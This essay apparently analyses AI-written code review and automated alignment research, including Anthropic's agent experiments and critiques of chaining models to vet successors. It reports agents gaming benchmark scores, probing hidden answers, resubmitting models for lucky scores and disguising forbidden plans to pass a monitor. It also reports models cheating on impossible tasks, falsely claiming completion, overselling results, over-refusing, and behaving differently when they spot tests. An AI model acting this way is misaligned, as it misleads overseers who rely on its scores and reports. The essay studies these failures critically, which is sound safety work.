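AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end. He and his colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times in each developer's output to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the 89% in the table also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

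Quality didn't visibly suffer. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It is much weaker evidence that the lost review did no harm. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 40%, and their share of all changes fell only because other changes grew faster. Defects may also take longer to notice and revert when fewer people have read the code. The paper had no data on defects, incidents or how easily engineers could maintain the code.

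Other studies also find human reviewers paying less attention. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from people, but those comments may not all have come from people. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

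Code review is also spreading less knowledge among developers. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests by agents. For 79% of them, one developer per pull request did all the reviewing and fixing. If that developer leaves, the team may have nobody who has read the code.

### Defects after release

Companies that sell tools for monitoring or testing software report worse results than He and colleagues found. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams went from low to high use of AI. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* summarises a New Relic study in which managers rated AI code above human code at review, but the AI code caused nearly twice as many critical problems once it was running.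 Checksum (2026) surveyed 105 engineering leaders, 61% of whom had released AI-written code that caused an incident within the past 90 days.

Checksum's figure shows little, since AI code will cause most incidents wherever AI writes most of the code. The other two make comparisons, but teams that adopt AI heavily may also be building newer and less stable products. He and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing developers with their own earlier work. The findings don't strictly conflict, because engineers often fix an incident with a new change and leave the original in place, so the original never counts as a revert. The vendors have an interest in bad news, but the most neutral study didn't measure incidents, so the question remains open.

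### What reviewers understand

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code. Most (58%) said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

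At 47% of the organisations, agents review their own code. The survey also asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. CodeRabbit benefits if readers worry about review, but the respondents were admitting a weakness of their own, which people don't usually exaggerate.

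### Whether someone has to understand the code

Some engineers think people must understand any code they are responsible for. Others think it is enough to understand the specification, the checks and the record of how the code was made.

One argument for understanding the code is that a reader can notice things no specification mentions. Tests of the shop's charges wouldn't reveal an unrequested log of card numbers, but a person reading the code would probably ask what it was for. Understanding also helps when somebody has to repair a failure that nobody foresaw. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An engineer who can't follow a change also has little basis for refusing it, so the approval adds little, as was the case with QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod.

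One argument for the other side is that reading code is a poor check. Several people reviewed the change that made Claude forgetful, and none of them saw the bug. Reading the code would not have exposed the shop's voucher mistake either, because the code matched its specification. Osmani tells developers that their job is to deliver "code you have proven to work", and there are better ways to prove that than reading it. StrongDM's software factory takes this view furthest. Cate (2026) points out in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that most teams instead have the harder task of working on existing systems that both people and agents change.

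Compilers are the best precedent for this view. Nearly all programmers rely on a compiler they have never read, and release machine code that nobody has looked at. They are still responsible for the result, and hardly anyone considers them negligent.

The comparison between compilers and agents is incomplete, though. A programmer who ignores the machine code has read the source code, which specifies what the program must do in every case. A request to an agent is usually a few sentences of English that leave most decisions open, and how the agent made them may be visible only in the code. Specialists have also read and tested the compiler, and millions of people use the same one, so a bug that one user reports gets fixed for everyone. An agent's program is new each time and may have no other users. Agents also sometimes adjust their code to get past the tests, which compilers don't do.

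These differences shrink as the specification becomes more complete. Understanding the specification and the checks may well be enough for the Bun translation or a standard encryption routine, but not for a change to an old billing system whose rules exist mainly in the code. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review, but that changes to payments, access rules or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. The company also tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and sends a careless engineer's changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

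Few companies keep the records that such a policy needs. In the LeadDev survey, 30% tracked how much AI they used and 22% tracked the defects that reached users. A company that wanted to stop reading some of its code could first have engineers closely review 300 randomly chosen changes of that kind. If they found no serious defects, the 3/t bound would put the rate of serious defects below about 1%. This assumes the engineers would have spotted a defect, which the company could test by planting a few.

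At Anthropic, the code that trains and evaluates new models is the hardest to judge from past incidents. When claude.ai goes down, users notice within minutes and engineers can trace the cause. But if a scoring routine gives a new model slightly too much credit, nothing crashes, and a wrong but believable number ends up in a report. Mistakes like that don't show up in an analysis of past claude.ai incidents, and an AI reviewer that misunderstood the score in the same way as the code's author would miss them too.

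## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's agents also do research, including on how to align AI models. Alignment work produces a training method and a claim that the method makes a model behave better, so somebody has to check the claim as well as the code. In April and August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published two experiments in which teams of Claude agents worked on alignment problems and outscored people.

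### A weak teacher and a stronger student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can study a small version of that problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The student learned only from the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong.

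A student that copies its teacher faithfully also copies its mistakes, so a good training method has to draw on what the student already knows. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0.97 would mean the student was right 79.4% of the time, not 97%. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

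Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, and they shared results on a forum. One of their simpler methods scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them.

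The setup of the comparison favours the agents. Even at ten hours a day, the two people would have worked only 140 hours in total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

### How much of the 97% carries over

The agents could submit answers to the test questions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents therefore tuned their methods against the test set. Some agents trained a model many times with different random settings, kept the version that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. Others worked out hidden answers by changing their response to a single question and checking whether the score rose.

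None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Results on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was about double the best human-tuned score. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

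The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show how the best method would do at that scale. The method they tried relies on the strong model's own preferences between replies, and on production data these were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely, but they also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on.

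### Fixes for ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader job. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave and, for each one, a small open model that showed the problem. Four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop:

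1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, which checks it against the rules and the paper.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result.

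The rules barred agents from training the small model on answers written by Claude or any other stronger model. Copying Claude would probably have raised the scores, but it would have shown only that Claude behaves well. Copying would also be no use for aligning the most capable model, which has no stronger model to copy. Most methods used the small model's own answers instead.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

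The table gives the share of the gap closed, from Chen and colleagues. The human column includes ideas that failed the check for damage.

| Alignment failure | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception (contradicting its own beliefs under pressure) | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 10% |
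| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none submitted |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | none submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none submitted |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 12% |

Because of what they had learned in April, Chen and colleagues never showed the agents a test question, so the agents couldn't work out its answer by trial and error. They also kept a further benchmark for each of the ten failures in an account that the agents couldn't read. A model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on nearly every failure when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge scores the worst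 of the resulting behaviour.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, 28people submitted 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had at least a year's experience in AI safety, had published on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' search overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers paid people $150.

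However, the people submitted one written proposal, which the research team implemented, and they never saw a score. With a geometric mean, an idea that improves four benchmarks and slightly worsens a fifth gets zero, and its author could not revise it. The agents could see the result and try again, about 150 times per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

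The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the top score would still be about 8 points too high.

Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look even larger, with 85% for the agents and 20% for people. But the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The best human idea reached 68% and used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method. Both recorded the model's answers when it was asked plainly and trained it to give the same answers under pressure.

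Thirty agent runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. This suggests that agents can find a direction without help once somebody has defined the score.

### What the benchmark decides

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. Automated research is more dangerous when people have to evaluate results they are bad at judging, but here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The argument has merit, because a benchmark applies the same rule to every method, and nobody could have carefully rerun all 1,601.

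A benchmark, though, shows only whether a score went up. People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each. On some benchmarks, and in Petri, an AI model judges whether an answer is bad. The trusted base therefore includes these human choices, the benchmarks and the AI judges. Unlike a tired reviewer's mistakes, which vary from day to day, a flaw in a benchmark is there every time, so agents that try enough methods can learn to exploit it.

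The main deception benchmark is a narrow measure. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, so a model that told the same lie both times would look honest.

Such gaps matter more under repeated optimisation, as they did for coding agents that could see their tests. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Using several benchmarks at once, as the main experiment did, is a sensible defence.

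A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. In the single-benchmark runs, one of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues expected this problem and added the check in advance, but they can't add checks for side effects nobody has anticipated.

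The checks they did have also missed some damage. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used only 200 prompts, so it missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If the training had made no difference, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The ten tests shared prompts and some starting models, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but the loss is probably real.

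Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top also seems to have achieved little. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

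Cheating appeared in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the winning methods came from an attempt that the researchers identified as cheating. But the final reviewer was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it caught many attempts because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

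An undetected error would do little harm here, since nobody relies on these small test models. In a deployed model, a fix that lowered the deception score without reducing deception would leave developers trusting a model they shouldn't, and they could no longer rely on the benchmark to detect the deception.

Anthropic has already tried the method on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the score on a Petri audit, which had served as the independent test in the main experiment. Production training must also address far more than ten failures, and Chen and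 colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a different kind of task, based on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has drifted from what the model usually receives.

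For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. The agents hadn't seen the authors' papers, and the answers weren't online.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this part of a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

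The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting drift, and when none worked, it concluded that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

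The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were quick to give up their more marketable claims when the evidence didn't support them.

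Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had already worked out their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, repeating the data-drift task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced most of the same failings. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, a failing that doesn't depend on the graders' judgment.

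### Why the verdicts differ

Chen's and Kirgis's experiments gave agents different tasks. Both used Opus 4.8, which succeeded in Chen's and failed in Kirgis's, so a difference in capability can't explain the results. Before Chen's agents started, people had chosen the failures, found the benchmarks and defined a numerical measure of success. An agent could test a guess in half an hour, read the score and guess again. Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, and their feedback was mostly written criticism, which, unlike a score of zero, an agent can answer with a caveat.

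Kirgis and colleagues therefore class the April experiment as a task that a program can verify. Anthropic called the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and warned that most alignment problems aren't as neat.

The judges also looked for different things. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. A conference reviewer might have rejected many of those for lack of originality, even though some of them worked. Conversely, somebody could turn the question about drifting data into a benchmark by collecting real datasets with known changes and scoring each detector on them, and Opus 4.8 might do well on it. But the agents chose data badly, so a person would probably have to build that benchmark.

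Expert judgement can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Authors who have spent months on a question should judge work on it better than an average reviewer, but they are scarce. Kirgis and colleagues graded only two papers, far fewer than the 1,601 methods the August experiment produced.

Developers could use both kinds of check. In the August experiment, the agent wrote up every method before seeing its result. Experts could grade a random sample of these write-ups, mixed with the human proposals, without knowing who wrote which. Anthropic has also published the code for both experiments, so an outside group could score the winning methods on benchmarks that Anthropic didn't choose.

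## Using each AI model to assess the next

The agents in Anthropic's August experiment worked on small models that nobody relies on. Some researchers want AI models to do the more serious job of helping establish that the next, more capable model is safe. That model would then help assess its successor, and so on, up to systems far more capable than any person.

### A chain of trusted models

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now leading alignment research at Anthropic, proposed this approach in *Alignment MVP* (2022), where "MVP" stands for minimal viable product. He thought people might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided, but that they could build one AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research, then use it to align more capable systems. He expected people to be able to supervise its work because evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one.

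The plan appeals to developers largely because it is fast. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that safety researchers and chief executives worry that human effort won't be enough once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

Three years after Leike's post, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, described the target as AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a system should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the automated researcher, and would probably reach aligned superintelligence faster with its help.

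*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (Clymer, 2025) considers when people should hand over the work to AI. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, about 20 years of work for one person. Someone might still press a button to approve each deployment, but they couldn't know whether the results were sound. Clymer asks whether a handover would be at least as safe as keeping human overseers, who also make mistakes, rather than whether it would be safe in absolute terms.

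*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a sequence of steps. The paper criticises the plan and comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first step, people satisfy themselves that Agent 0 isn't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and copies of Agent 0 then produce an overall safety assessment of Agent 1, a final judgement of how likely the new model is to be unsafe, based on all the evidence. If the risk is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2.

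Each assessment has to support two claims. For Agent 1, these are that it isn't scheming and that people will be able to judge its research well enough to produce a sound assessment of Agent 2. If Agent 1 were honest but nobody could judge its research, only the first claim would be true.

Small doubts about each assessment add up over a long chain, as they do in a long safety argument. If errors are independent, ten assessments that are each 95% likely to be right have only about a 60% chance of all being right. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the developer would need each assessment to be about 99.5% reliable. An early error also does more damage than a late one, because every later assessment then depends on an unsafe model.

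### Judging research by its source

Carlsmith applies the distinction between product and process evidence to research. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by reading it, while most other people have to ask who wrote and reviewed it.

People usually combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob couldn't have invented anything so elaborate. A superintelligent Bob could have invented it, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer has hidden. The review is good enough only if the manager has some other reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

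Alignment becomes partly a question about process when each AI model helps to assess the next. People first assess Agent 1 as a product, and it becomes part of the process when it helps to assess Agent 2. Confidence in Agent 5 therefore depends on what people knew about each of its predecessors, much as confidence in a compiler can depend on the compilers that built it.

### What tests of the new model can't settle

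Thorough testing of each finished model may not remove this dependence, because some of the most informative tests are too dangerous to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin calls tasks that require such tests "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a patient a new drug shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

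Griffin, who wrote the note for his colleagues at the AI Security Institute in 2026, thinks the trade-off is less severe for research that makes AI more capable. A company can try an AI system on practice tasks, then on small real ones, and eventually see whether it makes money. Even a vague task, such as writing a good document about company culture, eventually has some effect on profit. The direct test of alignment, by contrast, would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether a catastrophe follows. Safe alternatives, such as asking people whether the alignment research looks good, may not measure whether the system is aligned.

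This argument has less force for today's models, which developers can test in simulations where misbehaviour harms nobody. However, a capable model may recognise the simulation and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models are getting better at spotting invented data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

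In OpenAI's own study of this, some models were prone to "metagaming", which here means reasoning about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is surprising because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is checking. The tests underestimated how well these models would behave, but future tests could overestimate it. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. However, a safety assessment needs more than a comparison, because the safer of two models may still not be safe enough.

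### Research tasks that people judge badly

A scheming model could sabotage the research meant to expose it, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no model schemes. They worry that research could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, leading a developer to confidently deploy a misaligned model. They are not worried here about researchers failing to find a solution, because the researchers would know they had failed.

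Their argument starts from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. Others are hard to supervise, which for Bowkis and colleagues means that people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong.

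The history of science has many examples of widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists recover from such mistakes because they can keep testing their hypotheses. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected their mistakes less well. In alignment, developers might not discover such a mistake until they have deployed a dangerous model.

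Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes at two levels. In an output-level failure, a piece of research reaches the wrong conclusion. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they measure substitutes, such as a model's answers in an honesty test, and judge how much evidence the result provides about alignment. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and they can get it wrong even if the experiment was faultless. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece of research is right, within its stated uncertainty, but somebody combines the pieces wrongly.

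Giving agents the well-defined tasks and people the loosely defined ones would still leave agents making many small judgements. For example, an agent that tests a new model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, invent a situation, interpret what the model does and decide what to report. A person who reads only that the model misbehaved in 2% of trials doesn't see those choices.

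### Why the errors may be harder to find

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to find.

1. Training rewards approval. If people train agents on their own ratings of research, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to them. The errors that remain are the ones those people tend to miss.
2. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the experiment to the model under test. Human researchers are unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
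3. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to go wrong together, so agreement between them counts for less. People share biases too, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts some joint failures even between separate teams, but identical copies should be worse.
4. Agents produce a great deal of research. Reviewers have to hurry, and the assessment rests on a larger body of work with more hidden connections.
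5. The alignment of a superintelligent system may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

The third reason has the best evidence so far, from the experiments on models that choose the same wrong answers. The fifth is a guess about future systems and might never apply if people refuse to act on arguments they can't follow.

A hypothetical example shows how the first reason would work. Suppose a set of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. The developer then trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, and the agents make 90% fewer obvious errors and 10% fewer subtle ones. In the next set of papers, the reviewers find 9 errors and miss 17.

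The number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 88%, but the number they miss has fallen by only about a third. A developer who judged the agents by the errors reviewers found would be far too confident in them. If the agents also wrote ten times as many papers, reviewers would miss about 170 errors in total, although each paper would still be better than before. Errors can become harder to find without becoming more common, and Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI-made research *could* contain more errors than human research after review.

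The effect would be greater if agents also designed the measures of success. In April, Anthropic's automated researchers tried to raise a score that people had invented. If an agent invents a score with a hidden flaw, the flaw affects all later research that uses the score.

### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Aggregation is the less familiar problem, because it can go wrong even when nobody has made a mistake in any single paper. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers is unreliable.

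The example has no numbers, but they are easy to add. Suppose each paper reports a test that a non-scheming model always passes and a scheming model passes a third of the time. A non-scheming model is then three times as likely to pass each test. If we start with even odds and treat the ten passes as independent, the odds that the model is not scheming become 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. That leaves about a 0.002% chance that the model is scheming.

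Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false, a scheming model passes all ten tests as easily as an honest one. The tests would then be uninformative. Overall, a scheming model has about a 10% chance of passing all ten, while an honest model is certain to. Starting again from even odds,

chance of scheming = 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

This is more than 5,000 times the first answer, though both use the same ten results. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%. One paper that didn't depend on the theory, and also favoured safety by 3 to 1, would lower it to about 3%. Testing the theory until only a 1% doubt remained would lower it to about 1%.

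The calculation is simple once somebody has identified the shared assumption, but identifying it is hard. Two papers that use the same technique obviously depend on each other. Other dependencies are harder to see, and a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are. Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed drawing dependencies as a network of probabilities, which helps with the ones that people have noticed. An agent could instead select the few papers that matter most, leaving fewer to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection.

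Using different kinds of evaluator should also help, for the same reason the one independent paper did. OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and systems in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For example, Apollo Research will look for covert behaviour, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. The four organisations could still share a mistaken assumption, especially one they get from OpenAI.

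A developer can also reduce the risk of overconfidence by giving AI-written research less weight. But a thousand new papers might then change the assessment very little, and the plan would lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

### Whether today's models are a sound first link

The chain has to start with a model that people have good reason to trust. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic about this than ever. His main evidence was automated auditing, which works the same way as Petri. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Leike called the measure "very imperfect" but the best available.

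*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that newer models are better aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

In April, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a post called *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Bowkis and colleagues cite it as evidence that models oversell incomplete work. They also cite the developers' own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

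Leike and Greenblatt could both be largely right. The audits Leike describes put a model in situations such as helping to run a shop on the dark web, where a judge can fairly easily tell whether it has misbehaved. Overselling is harder to detect, because someone reading long, difficult research may not know whether the work is complete. It is also more serious for this plan, because a research agent that routinely exaggerates its results could distort a safety assessment even if it has no harmful goals.

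Leike responds to worries about the quality of AI research by arguing that people will still be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, since alignment research is their own field. He adds that agents that lack good judgement about which ideas to pursue can make up for this by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments several times.

A commenter on the post objected that this judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. An agent uses it when deciding how to organise code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody could check it all. Closely related models would also make the same mistakes, with no independent group to correct them. Repeating an experiment exposes chance results, but not a misreading that every copy of the model shares. Leike himself reports that his team worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of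 2025 without making much progress.

### Four ways to strengthen the chain

Defenders of the plan want to keep the steps between models small. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but goes over the edge after a hard one. The ball rolling back represents the agents noticing what has gone wrong and repairing it. He admits he doesn't know whether real models behave like this.

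Making the steps smaller achieves little by itself, because more steps are then needed. Replacing ten steps that are each 95% reliable with twenty steps half the size improves the overall odds only if each new step is more than about 97.5% reliable. Repair helps much more, because if each generation fixed four out of five mistakes before they did any harm, ten steps would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%. Defenders of this approach therefore need to show that models find and repair faults in their predecessors' work, including faults that people didn't know about.

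Developers also need to show that a model slightly more capable than the last one differs only slightly in other respects. One commenter on Clymer's post imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. The musician might do terrible damage even if their kindness was real, because the new job needs skills that the old one didn't test.

Another approach is to train agents on tasks with checkable answers and hope that what they learn carries over to fuzzy ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such plans, asked in a comment on Clymer's post how an AI could learn better judgement than its judges have. If a foundation underestimates the dangers of AI and gives its essay prizes to people who reassure it, a model trained on its verdicts will learn to be reassuring. Clymer replied that agents would get most of their abilities from tasks with known answers, and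 that they could also learn to imitate how sensible people change their minds instead of their current opinions.

Whether this works depends on how training generalises, which researchers can partly test. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and testing it on problems of difficulty 2, which people can still mark. The result is evidence about how the model would do at difficulty 3, where people can't mark the answers. Defenders of this approach would need to show that the pattern continues beyond the problems people can mark.

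Alignment poses a further problem. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. People might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments.

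A different method breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to a single point that a person can decide. Carlsmith doubts this could always work. He thinks a large team of untrained online workers would struggle to assess new string theory research, even if AI models divided up the task and debated it in front of them.

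For debate to work here, the parts of an assessment must be easier to judge than the whole, and somebody must be able to combine the answers. Some parts may not be easier to judge, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Existing methods for combining answers mostly treat the parts as steps in a deduction, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, a judge could assess every paper correctly and still arrive at 0.002%. Bowkis's co-authors on this criticism include Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the original proposal for debate in 2018.

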